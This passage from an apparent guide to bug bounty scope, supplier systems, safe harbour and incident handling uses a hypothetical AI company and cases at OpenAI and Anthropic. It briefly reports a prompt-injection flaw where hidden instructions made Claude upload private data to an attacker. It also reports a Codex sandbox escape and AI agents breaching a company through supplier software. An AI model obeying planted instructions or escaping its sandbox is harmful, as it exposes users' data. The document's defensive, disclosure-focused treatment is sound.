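|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosure policy, February 2025 | Covered | Probably covered, except dependency hijacking and recent zero-days | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded if a third party runs them |
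| Anthropic, bounty, May 2026 | Covered, as core or non-core | Probably covered, with similar exceptions | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| OpenAI, security bounty, April 2023 | Covered | Dormant open-source projects excluded | No clause at launch; forum excluded by July 2026 | Covered where OpenAI's confidential information is exposed | Accounts differ on other people's plugins |
| OpenAI, safety bounty, March 2026 | Covered for abuse and safety risks | No clause | No clause | No clause | Covered for material harm, within third parties' terms |
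| Microsoft, general rule, December 2025 | Covered from release | Critical flaws covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear, unless a critical flaw affects Microsoft's services |
| Microsoft, Microsoft 365, October 2026 | Listed services covered | Covered with a qualifying impact | Excluded | Only with a qualifying impact on a listed service | Only with a qualifying impact on a listed service |

The programmes differ most in how they treat outside tools and supplier components that run on the company's own servers. Where the programmes mention supplier-hosted services, they mostly exclude them. This is understandable, since a company may not have the authority to permit tests on someone else's servers.

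### Pages that look like the company's own

A wildcard is a scope entry that covers every address ending in the company's domain, so it can appear to permit tests of pages that suppliers host. A wildcard for Larkfield's domain, for example, would appear to include the help centre, although Deskwell runs it.

Microsoft asks people who find flaws to look up each page's IP address in WHOIS, the public records of who holds domains and IP addresses, and confirm that Microsoft owns it. This check would identify a supplier's system if the supplier has its own servers. It could fail if the supplier rents servers from Microsoft's cloud, because the records may then list Microsoft as the owner. The check is even less useful for a smaller AI company that rents servers, since its products and its suppliers' services may run on the same cloud.

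The company can usually tell who hosts a subdomain more easily than a finder can, because it set up the subdomain and pays the supplier. It could add the host's name beside each entry in the scope in a few minutes, which would save finders from guessing.

A supplier's page is just as dangerous after a company excludes it from its bug bounty. Microsoft added community forums to the exclusions for its online services in September 2020, almost six years before Hacktron entered OpenAI's accounts through a forum that OpenAI had also excluded. An exclusion protects the supplier from unauthorized tests, but attackers will ignore it, so the company needs another way to check what an intruder could reach from the page.

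### Products that nobody has listed yet

New products often have the least-tested code, and a manually updated list of in-scope systems may leave them out when reports would be most useful. Microsoft includes new online services from the day of release. Anthropic accepts reports about beta features but ranks them as non-core for a month, perhaps because its own engineers are still finding many of the same bugs. OpenAI plans short campaigns that offer extra money to researchers who test newly launched features, according to Help Net Security.

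Any of these is better than leaving the finder to guess. But even when a product is in scope, the company may still consider some of its features out of scope. For example, in February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers, reported a flaw in Codex that let an attacker escape the sandbox and run code with the user's permissions. Codex's maker had reproduced the behaviour by April 6, but a week later it rejected the report as out of scope for its bounty. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it didn't accept bounties and asked when a fix would arrive. The maker answered that the flaw was not in the default Codex product surface.

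A flaw in a non-default feature may well deserve a lower priority, since fewer people use the feature. But a bounty's scope is a poor reason to reject a report when the finder has asked for no money. The scope determines what the company offers to pay for, and its engineers still have to decide whether users need a fix.

### Connections between listed systems

The forum case also shows that an asset list can name every system correctly and still leave gaps. rootxharsh and colleagues describe their route as a chain of eight links from libheif to GitHub. One link is OpenAI's sign-in, which connected the forum to ChatGPT and Codex. A list could include ChatGPT and exclude the forum, yet leave unclear whether the forum's sign-in token was in scope.

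OpenAI's later partnership with Hacktron suggests that the company is aware of this gap. Zhang says the aim is to find "complex vulnerabilities at the boundaries between interconnected systems". A public programme can cover some of these vulnerabilities by treating the company's end of each connection as an asset. For Larkfield, these assets would include the token it issues to help-centre visitors, the token's permissions, and the customer data it sends to Deskwell.

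Naming every connection would show attackers who the company's suppliers are. The company can avoid this with a general sentence that puts its end of all connections in scope. Finders will sometimes have to work out where the company's end stops, but they can do that for the connections they come across without seeing a full list.

### A model clause

Larkfield could use a list to decide where finders may test and a rule based on effect to decide which reports it wants. Its scope might read as follows:

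> You may test the systems on our asset list, which names the host of each one. You may not test a system that another firm hosts, even at a Larkfield address, unless the list states that the firm has agreed. You may test any product that we write and host from the day we release it, including beta versions, even if we have not yet listed it. You may also test our side of any connection to another firm's system, using only your own accounts. Our side includes sign-in, tokens, settings and the data we send. Please report any flaw that could expose our users, our data or our services, whoever wrote or runs the faulty system. This request does not give you permission to test that system.

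The clause leaves payment to separate rules because Larkfield may want to hear about many flaws it doesn't want to reward. The safe harbour also needs its own wording. Three hypothetical reports show how well the clause works.

In one report, a finder signs in to the help centre with her own account. With her browser's built-in tools, she sees that code on the help page can read the token for her private chats. She reports this without uploading anything to Deskwell's server. Item 3 puts the flaw in scope, and Larkfield can repair it that afternoon. If Larkfield had copied the usual exclusion for missing cookie flags, its triage staff might have closed the report. Larkfield should therefore limit that exclusion to cookies that can't open an account.

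Another finder uploads a malicious picture to the help centre, takes control of Deskwell's server and sends Larkfield a full description. Item 4 covers the report because customers' questions and tokens pass through that server, but item 1 forbids the test. Larkfield should therefore read the report and act on it without treating the test as authorized. This is awkward, but it seems better than the alternatives. If Larkfield refused to read the report, its customers would stay at risk, and if it treated the test as permitted, it would be making a decision that belongs to Deskwell. OpenAI drew a similar distinction when it gave a reward for the flaw on its own side but not for the actions against Discourse.

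The last report, from an automated scanner, lists 40 outdated outside components on Larkfield's servers but doesn't explain how anyone could attack them. Larkfield hosts the servers and has listed them, so the finder was allowed to look. Item 4 also seems to cover the report, since almost any old component "could" expose something. A few hundred reports like this would overwhelm the triage staff.

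Larkfield could demand a working attack for every report, but that would go too far. Hacktron knew about the missing libheif fixes before it had a working attack. If its researchers had stopped there and reported that the forum still accepted pictures that went to a vulnerable library, the report would have been correct and useful. A better solution is to ask for a believable route from an outsider to the flaw:

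> 5. If you cannot safely demonstrate a flaw, give its CVE identifier or describe the faulty behaviour, and explain how an outsider could reach it. We may close reports that give only a version number.

The scanner's report fails this test. A report that named CVE-2026-32882 and explained that the forum passed uploaded iPhone photos to libheif would pass, even if the finder had never sent a malicious picture. Triage staff would still need to check whether the supplier had installed a backported fix, since a component with an old version number may already contain it.

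## Giving permission to test a supplier's systems

Larkfield's model scope forbids tests on systems that other firms host unless those firms have agreed. Larkfield cannot waive that condition alone, because hacking laws generally depend on whether someone had permission to enter a computer, and only Deskwell can give permission for Deskwell's servers. Larkfield can promise not to sue a finder who breaks into the help centre, but Deskwell could still sue or call the police.

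HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies on the platform can adopt, contains the same limit. A company that adopts it tells finders that "we are not able to authorize security research on third-party infrastructure" and that the statement does not bind third parties.

### Testing, reporting and payment

"Out of scope" can mean that finders may not test a system, that the company doesn't want reports about it, or that the company won't pay for them. Programmes often leave finders to guess which. Anthropic's bounty, for example, lists out-of-scope findings that are "excluded from rewards". The list includes missing cookie flags, which a finder can spot without harming anyone, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks elsewhere in the same policy, but a finder who reads only the list could think they are just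 unpaid.

OpenAI separates the three questions when it deals with problems in its models' output. It extends its safe harbour to people who research them, sends their reports to a separate form, and pays nothing apart from occasional rewards for academic work. A company could treat suppliers' systems in the same way. Larkfield's answers for the help centre might look like this:

| What the finder does | May they do it? | Who should get the report? | Will Larkfield pay? |
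|---|---|---|---|
| Reads their own Larkfield token in their own browser | Yes | Larkfield | Yes, if the token opens private chats |
| Finds the picture flaw in a private copy of Deskwell's software | Yes, if Deskwell's licence allows it | Deskwell, and Larkfield if its help centre seems affected | Larkfield's choice |
| Uploads a malicious picture to the live help centre | Only if Deskwell has agreed | Both | Larkfield's choice |
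| Uses another customer's token to open that customer's chats | No | Both, as soon as the finder sees the token | Not for this step |

### The law in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and in some cases lets the victim sue. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act for good-faith security research, according to a CyberScoop article about HackerOne's newer safe harbour. This should help a finder who enters a supplier's server with good intentions. But it is only a policy for federal prosecutors, which the department could reverse, and it doesn't stop a supplier from suing. Deskwell could therefore still sue a finder who breaks into the help centre, even if the finder has Larkfield's promise and prosecutors decline to bring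 charges.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access an offence. Computer Weekly reports that many British security professionals say the Act could criminalise their work, because they sometimes need to enter a computer without explicit permission. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* reports that Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised in December 2025 to add a statutory defence for people who find and report flaws, if they meet certain safeguards.

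Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 Jarvis told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that the next day the opposition argued for a clause requiring ministers to review the need for a defence within a year of another bill becoming law. In May the government included reform of the Act in its National Security Bill, The Record reported. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence that researchers had hoped for. It was still only a proposal then, so a finder in the UK could not rely on it.

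More than one country's law may apply to a single test. The US charging policy, for example, wouldn't protect a finder in the UK from a British prosecutor.

Suppliers also have a practical reason to object to tests they haven't approved. According to HackerOne, some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so a clear statement of permission may help a company show that a test was not a reportable data breach. If a finder enters Deskwell's server without permission, Deskwell may have to consider whether to notify its customers and regulators, even if the finder looked at almost no data.

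### What the safe harbours promise

Anthropic's safe harbour binds only Anthropic. The company promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, but it doesn't promise to speak up for a researcher if someone else sues them. It decides in its "sole determination" whether the researcher made a good-faith effort. HackerOne advises against letting the company decide this alone. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree, then turn to common practice if they can't.

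Anthropic also requires finders to comply with all applicable laws "at all times". Under a strict reading, someone who finds a flaw in Anthropic's own sign-in and then unlawfully enters a supplier's server to prove it might lose the safe harbour for both steps.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI describes testing that complies with its policy as "authorized". The word matters because the US hacking offence depends on whether access was authorized, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors. The practical difference is probably small, since Anthropic's invitation to test its systems would be hard to read as anything but permission.

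OpenAI bases its policy on disclose.io, a project that publishes standard terms for such programmes. The project's template, *Safe Harbor*, covers only legal claims that the company controls and does not bind independent third parties. A company that uses the template promises not to "initiate or support" legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. The word "support" should stop the company from helping a supplier sue the finder. The company also promises that if a third party sues, it will make known that the finder complied with the policy. OpenAI may have changed some of this wording, but under the template neither promise covers a finder who deliberately enters an excluded system.

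Neither company explains what happens to a finder who starts on an in-scope system and ends up on a supplier's. This can easily happen by accident. A finder testing Larkfield's chat product might follow a redirect and send several requests to Deskwell before noticing the new address. Under the disclose.io wording, Larkfield would not act against the finder over those requests, though Deskwell could. Once the finder notices, any further test is deliberate. Larkfield could remove most of the doubt with two sentences:

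> If you reach another firm's system by accident, stop and tell us. You keep our safe harbour for everything you did before you noticed.

HackerOne's standard terms are a little more generous than Anthropic's. A company that adopts them treats good-faith research as authorized, waives any conflicting terms of service, and promises to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else takes legal action. New programmes on the platform get these terms by default. The terms don't add any systems to a programme's scope.

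In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) added a safe harbour for AI research. It covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or getting round its safety rules, which may not count as security research under the older terms. It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which could complicate testing when one firm's model runs inside another firm's product. If Deskwell sold a support chatbot built on Larkfield's model, Larkfield could authorize research on the model through its own product, but a researcher would also need Deskwell's permission to test the chatbot.

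A safe harbour can also limit what the company tells third parties. GitHub may share the substance of a report with an affected third party, but only after telling the finder and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the finder's name only with written permission. Anthropic's bounty terms let it share report details with third parties "as needed" to fix a flaw. Anthropic protects finders' names, but it doesn't promise to get a commitment from the third party first. GitHub's rule protects finders better, though it could delay an urgent warning if the supplier's lawyers were slow to answer.

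### Ways to test lawfully

The safest way to study a supplier's software is to run a private copy, which the finder can crash or take over without touching anyone else's data. But the copy may be a different version from the one the supplier hosts, and it won't have the AI company's settings or sign-in. The finder can use it to confirm that Deskwell's software mishandles pictures, but not that Larkfield's token opens private chats.

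Some suppliers provide a test site instead. NodeBB, which also makes forum software, allows tests only on a site that runs its latest release and is reset daily. It treats reports of flaws found anywhere else as invalid, according to its *Bug Bounty*. This protects customers' live forums, but because the test site always runs the latest release, testers can't use it to find out whether a customer's forum is out of date. NodeBB also doesn't usually reward flaws caused by outdated dependencies, such as the libheif flaw at Discourse, although it considers them case by case.

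A finder can also test the AI company's side and stop before sending anything harmful to the supplier. This works for Larkfield's cookie because the finder can see the token in their own browser. It works less well when the login system sends a token directly from one firm's server to the other's, as many single sign-on systems do. The finder then can't see what the token permits and can only report a suspicion. Larkfield should take such a report seriously, since its engineers can look up the token's permissions without touching Deskwell's server.

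If the supplier has its own programme, the finder may be able to get permission through it, but should check whether the supplier permits tests on its customers' live sites or only on its own. Deskwell's permission wouldn't let anyone use Larkfield tokens found on Deskwell's server, because those tokens give access to Larkfield's systems. A test that begins in the help centre and ends in the chats needs permission from both firms.

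Larkfield could arrange this in its contract with Deskwell, preferably before it signs, when it has the most bargaining power. A suitable clause might read:

> Deskwell authorizes anyone who follows Larkfield's published bounty rules to test the copy of the help centre at the agreed test address. Deskwell will not bring or support legal action over these tests, and will publish this promise on its website. Testers may use only test accounts that Larkfield supplies. They may not test other customers' sites or overload Deskwell's servers. Deskwell may suspend testing at any time by telling Larkfield, which will announce the suspension at once. Tests completed before the announcement remain authorized.

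Deskwell is more likely to agree to tests on a separate copy than on the live help centre, because suppliers often keep many customers on shared servers. At Mintlify, a picture uploaded for one customer could load on another's domain. The copy must use Larkfield's real sign-in system, with test accounts, or the tests won't show whether the tokens give too much access. Deskwell must publish the promise because finders aren't parties to the contract and may not be able to enforce a promise made only to Larkfield. If Deskwell rents its servers from a cloud provider, it also needs to check that provider's rules on testing.

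A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for a small AI company. If that happens, Larkfield should mark the supplier's system as closed to testing and check its own side of the connection itself.

### What permission the forum researchers had

Hacktron's researchers tested a private copy first and then the live forum. The table lists the permission on record for each step, based on OpenAI's bounty rules as of November 2025.

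| Step | Where it happened | Permission on record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting libheif and developing the attack | A private copy of Discourse | The researchers needed none from OpenAI |
| Uploading the picture and taking control of the forum | The live forum, which Discourse hosted | OpenAI says its programme excluded this; the researchers' timeline lists no agreement from Discourse |
| Entering employees' ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI's systems | None listed; OpenAI's rules limited finders to their own accounts unless it authorized more |
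| Opening the pull request | OpenAI's private code repository | None listed; OpenAI's rules forbade using other people's data or confidential OpenAI data |

Tom's Hardware described the researchers as operating under OpenAI's bug bounty, but OpenAI's comment on the award contradicts this for the forum. OpenAI may have excluded the forum only after the bounty began. Around the bounty's launch in 2023, a user asked in the forum thread *OpenAI is now offering a Bug Bounty Program* whether the forum could go on the list of out-of-scope sites. This suggests it wasn't on the list then, though the user may have missed it.

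Discourse's position is harder to judge. Its HackerOne programme might have allowed some tests on hosted forums, so the researchers may have had permission to enter the server. But rootxharsh and colleagues don't claim this in their timeline, which shows no contact with Discourse before their report. Even if Discourse had agreed, its permission would not have covered OpenAI employees' accounts.

None of this establishes that the researchers broke the law. A prosecutor applying the Justice Department's policy would presumably consider that they reported the flaws within hours and that the pull request was harmless. OpenAI's spokesperson thanked them, according to CNA, and OpenAI paid them a bounty, so the company seems unlikely to bring a claim. But the researchers could not have counted on any of this when they uploaded the picture.

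They could have stopped after the attack worked on their private copy. Reporting the image flaw to Discourse at that point would have been enough to get it fixed. They could also have told OpenAI that the forum probably ran the same software and asked what the forum's sign-in tokens gave access to.

This second report might have failed if the researchers had stopped before taking control of the forum, because they would have had only a hypothesis about OpenAI's sign-in. Triage staff might well have closed it as theoretical, leaving everyone who logged in to the forum exposed to the next flaw in Discourse. That is a serious reason to go further, but it doesn't give a finder the right to accept risks on behalf of Discourse or the employees whose accounts they enter. OpenAI was better placed to avoid the dilemma. If Discourse had agreed, OpenAI could have offered a test forum connected to its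 real sign-in, where the researchers could have tried the whole attack on test accounts.

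## Handling a report about a supplier's flaw

A company should act on a report about a supplier's system even if the finder had no permission to test it. A sensible order is to reproduce the flaw, find out who can repair each part, limit the damage, tell the supplier, check where else the company uses the same software, keep the finder informed, and confirm the repair. In an urgent case, staff should limit the damage as soon as the report looks credible and do the other steps in parallel.

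Besides the forum case, another example is a report that Anthropic received in October 2026 from Cathedral, the startup that later joined OpenAI's security sprint. Cathedral had tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other firms' business software in less than 12 hours (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). The agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems.

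### Reproducing the flaw

A company's staff can freely reproduce only the part of an attack that happens on their own side. Larkfield's engineers, for example, can sign in to the help centre with a test account, copy its token and see whether the token opens that account's chats. To check the picture flaw, they need a private copy of Deskwell's software or an answer from Deskwell. If they insist on reproducing the whole attack, they may close a correct report because they had no right to test Deskwell's part.

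If staff close the report as out of scope because it gives a supplier's address, the developers never get a ticket and the company stays exposed. Staff often first learn of the mistake when the finder complains or they receive a second report of the same flaw.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake with its own product. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found that hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's account. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, Anthropic first treated this as a model safety issue and closed the report as out of scope. It later told Rehberger that such flaws were in scope and blamed a "process hiccup". Anthropic made this error even though it clearly owned the product, so such errors are probably more likely when a supplier is involved.

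Larkfield could reduce the risk by adding a question to its triage form: "Could this flaw reach our users, data or services?" If the answer is yes or unclear, an engineer should read the report before anyone closes it, even if the bounty won't pay for it.

### Finding who can repair each part

The company should then split the report into parts, each with one owner. Larkfield's login team owns the cookie, and Deskwell owns the picture handling. If the faulty code comes from an open-source library, Deskwell should normally tell the maintainers, since it knows how its software uses the library. If the whole report is on a single ticket, the login team might fix the cookie and close the ticket before anyone has written to Deskwell.

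This step goes faster if the company keeps a register that lists each supplier's security contact, the employee who manages the contract, and the data and credentials the supplier holds. Without it, triage staff may spend the first day finding out who bought the service. This is a particular problem with sales and personnel software, which departments often choose without much help from security engineers.

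Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings. According to Inc. Russia, he said they showed a gap in how Anthropic managed outside software suppliers and that the company could have done better. He also called the risk from outside applications connected to company systems a serious problem for the whole industry.

### Limiting the damage

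Before the supplier fixes the flaw, a company can usually limit the damage by revoking the tokens already in use, narrowing what new tokens permit, or disconnecting the service.

Revoking tokens shuts out anyone who has copied one, but customers then sign in again and receive new tokens. If Deskwell's server is still vulnerable, an attacker can copy those too, and the same unauthorized access will reappear in Larkfield's logs. Narrowing the tokens' permissions prevents this, because a token that opens only the help centre is of little use elsewhere. Tokens issued earlier may keep their old permissions until they expire, so Larkfield should narrow the permissions first and revoke the old tokens immediately afterwards.

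OpenAI took both measures after the forum report, according to the statement CNA carried. Discourse did not have its own fix ready until two days later, so revoking the stolen tokens might not have been enough.

In the Cathedral case, Anthropic disconnected the affected software and restored it only after the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the flaws, Inc. Russia reports. This is the safest measure, but staff can't use the software in the meantime. If Larkfield closed its help centre, customers would have nowhere to ask about the incident. Disconnecting makes most sense when the company can't narrow a supplier's access or doesn't know how far that access extends. The company must also cancel any standing credentials the supplier holds, since these keep working after someone removes the link from the website.

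Before revoking anything, the company should save its logs and a list of active sessions, which it will need to work out whether anyone else used the flaw. Anthropic requires finders to add their HackerOne username to every request and to register test accounts with a HackerOne email address, so its engineers can tell a finder's requests from an attacker's. A supplier's engineers would need to know about these labels to do the same.

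The finder's account of the test matters for the same reason. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If a finder leaves something out, the company may overlook a way in or spend days investigating the finder's traffic as if it came from a criminal. Larkfield should ask every finder for the times of the test, the accounts they used and any data they saw.

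### Telling the supplier

Larkfield should send its report through the supplier's security channel. Some firms publish the contact details in a file called security.txt on their website. OpenAI's file lists a link to its Bugcrowd page, an email address and a key for encrypting confidential messages. A message to an ordinary support desk could sit in a queue for days, and many employees may be able to read it. If Larkfield receives only an automated reply and no questions from an engineer, it should assume that the report has not reached the security team and try another contact.

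OpenAI has published a procedure for flaws that it finds in other firms' software, including software it uses itself. It first announced the policy in June 2025, and in OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) it explained that such disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), dated September 22, sets out the workflow:

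1. OpenAI's staff check that the flaw affects security. They write a report that typically describes the effect, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce it, sometimes with a ready-made test environment.
2. A security engineer reviews the report before it goes out. This applies to flaws that an automated system found as well as those that another engineer found.
3. A programme manager keeps the records and handles contact with the supplier.
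4. OpenAI generally uses the supplier's own intake procedure. It prefers a security email address or a private report on GitHub and avoids public bug trackers by default.
5. A member of the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the faulty software and, if so, brings in the teams responsible.

Human review matters because AI systems can produce reports faster than a supplier can read them. A wrong report also makes the supplier's staff less likely to take the next one seriously. Anthropic has a similar policy for flaws it finds in other people's software. It aims to send reports that a person has reviewed, with suggested fixes where possible, at a pace maintainers can absorb.

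OpenAI says it "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs" when it reports a flaw. It gives no reason, but it may not want to accept the publication rules that often come with a reward, or to compete with independent researchers for money it hardly needs. If a supplier accepts security reports only through a bounty platform, OpenAI would have to find another contact or make an exception, which the word "generally" allows.

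If a supplier doesn't cooperate, OpenAI may pass information to other bodies without the supplier's consent. These include CERTs, which are teams that coordinate responses to security problems, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Larkfield could do the same if Deskwell ignored several messages. A CERT may have better contacts at the supplier and be harder to ignore than one small customer.

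The workflow covers flaws that OpenAI discovers, so it doesn't clearly apply when an outside finder reports a supplier's flaw to OpenAI. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI promises not to disclose a finder's report outside the company and "relevant partners", consistent with the outbound policy. OpenAI presumably counts the supplier as a relevant partner and follows much the same steps as in the workflow, but a finder can't be sure of either.

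### Whether the finder or the company should write

Anthropic is more explicit that anyone who submits a report to its bounty gives it full rights to use the contents to fix flaws, which includes forwarding the details to a supplier without asking the finder again. Its rules also refer to flaws that third parties fix while Anthropic coordinates, so the company evidently expects to contact suppliers itself at times.

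The rules are less clear about whether the finder may warn the supplier. Finders must not reveal a flaw to a third party without Anthropic's written permission. On a strict reading, someone who reports a supplier's flaw to Anthropic first would have to wait for that permission before warning the supplier. But Anthropic also says finders are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services. In its older policy, Anthropic sends finders to the third party's own disclosure process and asks them to report a flaw separately to each AI company it affects. Anthropic probably doesn't want to stop anyone from warning a supplier, and it could make this clear by adding one sentence to the rules.

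The finder has good reasons to report the flaw to the supplier directly. They know it best, can answer the supplier's questions themselves, and may want credit or a reward. But the company has a contract with the supplier and probably a named contact there, and the supplier may respond faster to a customer. The company can also write on behalf of a finder who fears legal action.

If the finder and the company write to the supplier separately, the supplier may open two tickets for one flaw. Suppose the finder tells Deskwell that a picture can run code in customers' browsers, while Larkfield reports only strange files in the help centre. Deskwell might merge the tickets, follow the vaguer one and only limit the size of uploads. Larkfield could spot this if Deskwell asked questions that the finder had already answered, or described the flaw as less serious than the finder did.

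Many flaws in hosted services don't get a CVE identifier, so the firms often can't use one to match their reports. OpenAI, for example, generally assigns CVE identifiers only to flaws in software it distributes. When a flaw has no identifier, the firms need to quote each other's ticket numbers.

It is even worse if nobody tells the supplier because the finder and the company each assume the other has. Neither problem arose in the forum case, where rootxharsh and colleagues reported to OpenAI and Discourse separately on the same day. Cathedral also told Anthropic and the makers of the affected software, according to Inc. Russia.

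The best default is probably for the finder to send the supplier the technical report and for the company to follow it with a short message. They should agree on this within a day, and if the finder declines or doesn't answer, the company should send the full report itself. Larkfield's message might read:

> A finder sent you a report today about picture uploads (your reference 4471). We believe the flaw affects our help centre, so please treat this message as part of that report. We have limited what an intruder could reach on our side. Please tell us when you have repaired our copy, and whether your logs show that anyone used the flaw before today.

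The finder's report to Deskwell should leave out the details of Larkfield's cookie, at least until Larkfield has fixed the flaw. Deskwell needs to know only that the flaw can expose customers' accounts, so that it doesn't underestimate the danger.

### Checking for the same flaw elsewhere

OpenAI's outbound workflow includes checking whether OpenAI itself uses the affected software, because a flaw in one product may also be present in another. The company should search for the faulty component as well as the supplier's name. After the forum report, a company that searched only for Discourse would have missed libheif in its own picture uploads. If a later scan or another finder turns up the same CVE identifier, staff probably searched too narrowly.

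If Larkfield made the mistake of giving the help centre a token that opened private chats, it may have made the same mistake with its events page or job board. Deskwell's repair would not fix those sites, so Larkfield's login team should review every service that accepts a Larkfield login.

### Keeping the finder informed and confirming the repair

Finders can have trouble following a repair when another firm does part of it. The company should tell the finder which parts it considers its own responsibility, which it has passed on, and when to expect the next message. If it says nothing, the finder may retest the supplier's system to see whether the flaw is still there, or publish out of frustration, and repeated requests for updates are an early sign of this risk.

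The company should also avoid marking a report as resolved when it has fixed only its own part. OpenAI told Hacktron about its fix within a day but marked the report as resolved more than five weeks later, after Discourse had repaired the forum. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay.

To confirm the repair, Larkfield can repeat its own test of the cookie. For the picture flaw, it should ask Deskwell when the fix reached Larkfield's copy of the help centre, since a supplier may release a fix well before updating every customer. If Deskwell agrees, the finder can try the attack again. If someone closed the ticket on the day Deskwell promised a repair and recorded no date for the repair itself, Larkfield skipped this step.

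Many reports don't lead to a prompt repair. As of November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. The true share may be higher because Anthropic may not hear about every patch. Some reports may also have been too recent for a patch to be ready, and commercial suppliers with paid staff may do better than volunteers. Even so, a company that stops tracking a flaw once it has told the supplier could easily leave its users exposed.

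### The Mixpanel breach

A supplier can expose a company's data without a bug bounty researcher being involved, as in the November 2025 breach of Mixpanel, which measured visits to OpenAI's website for developers. Attackers used a text message to trick their way into some of Mixpanel's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

OpenAI said the exported data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, the websites that referred them, and their user or organisation IDs. It did not include chats, passwords, payment details or the keys developers use to reach OpenAI's models. The main danger was phishing, because a criminal who knows someone has an OpenAI account can write a more convincing fake message.

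OpenAI learned of the breach from Mixpanel, which detected it on November 8 according to SiliconANGLE, or November 9 according to OpenAI. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating but didn't share the affected data until November 25. OpenAI published its account the next day. The account doesn't include the date of Mixpanel's first warning, so it is unclear how long OpenAI knew about the breach before it could identify the affected users.

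Since OpenAI had no flaw of its own to repair, it had fewer options than in the forum case. It removed Mixpanel from its live services, examined the data, began notifying the people affected, and then stopped using the company. The removal kept new data from reaching Mixpanel but could not recover what the attacker had taken. OpenAI also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and said it would raise its requirements for all of them.

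In December OpenAI corrected its post about who was affected. The original mentioned only users of its developer service, but the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had notified these people along with everyone else, so the error was only in the public account. A register of whose data each supplier holds would make such errors less likely.

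A bounty inbox is a poor place for a supplier to report a breach, because its triage staff expect a flaw they can reproduce. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* provides a separate route for encrypted reports of security incidents.

The supplier may not be the first to notice a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a claim of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* cites reports that a handful of users had been using the model through a contractor's system since its launch. If that is right, neither Anthropic nor the contractor had stopped them. A company should therefore monitor how suppliers' accounts use its systems, as well as relying on suppliers to report problems.

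### Contract terms that make the procedure work

Larkfield can ask Deskwell to act quickly, but without a contract term it may have no way to insist. The most useful terms cover security contacts, notice periods and repair deadlines. They might read as follows:

> (1) Each firm will keep a security mailbox that staff read every day, including weekends, and will test it twice a year. (2) Deskwell will tell Larkfield within 48 hours of first suspecting that an intruder has reached Larkfield's data or credentials, even if it is still investigating. (3) Within five days of that notice, Deskwell will send the affected data, or its best list of affected users, with the relevant logs. (4) If a flaw lets an outsider run commands on the help centre or read customers' data, Deskwell will repair it within seven days of a report from anyone. If it cannot, it will switch off the faulty feature or let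 Larkfield suspend the service without charge. (5) Deskwell will confirm each repair in writing, with the date it reached Larkfield's copy.

A shared mailbox is a safer contact than a named employee, who may be on holiday or have left. A weekend report can also go unread until Monday if the supplier checks its security mail only on working days. Discourse answered Hacktron's Saturday report the next day.

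The most important detail in the notice period is when it starts. Suppliers may prefer to count from when they confirm a breach, because early suspicions are often wrong and a false alarm can damage their reputation. But an investigation can last weeks, and the customer can't protect anyone while it waits. Setting separate deadlines for the notice and the data is a reasonable compromise. If Mixpanel had worked under items 2 and 3, OpenAI would have had the data by November 16 at the latest, nine days sooner than it did. Mixpanel may have needed some of that time to work out what the attacker had exported, so item 3 accepts the best list available.

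Item 4 describes the flaw by its effect because severity scores can mislead. Under CVSS, only flaws that score 9.0 or more count as critical. Discourse rated the forum flaw at 8.8, so a deadline for "critical" flaws would not have covered it, even though it let an outsider take over the server. Item 4 also includes the words "from anyone" because Deskwell could otherwise argue that the deadline starts only when Larkfield itself complains.

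A deadline cannot guarantee that a difficult repair will be ready in a week. The right to suspend the service is probably more useful to Larkfield than the deadline, because Larkfield can suspend the service on its own.

A large supplier may refuse all of these terms. Larkfield can then reduce the risk by giving that supplier less data and narrower credentials. It also has to limit its own risk from open-source components, because volunteer maintainers have usually signed no contract with it and don't owe it notice or a repair.

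## Deciding whether to pay and how much

Once Larkfield has fixed its cookie and warned Deskwell, the finder will probably ask about a reward. The cookie flaw is Larkfield's own, and its bounty has a rate for it. The picture flaw is harder to price, because Larkfield benefited from hearing about it but Deskwell had to fix it.

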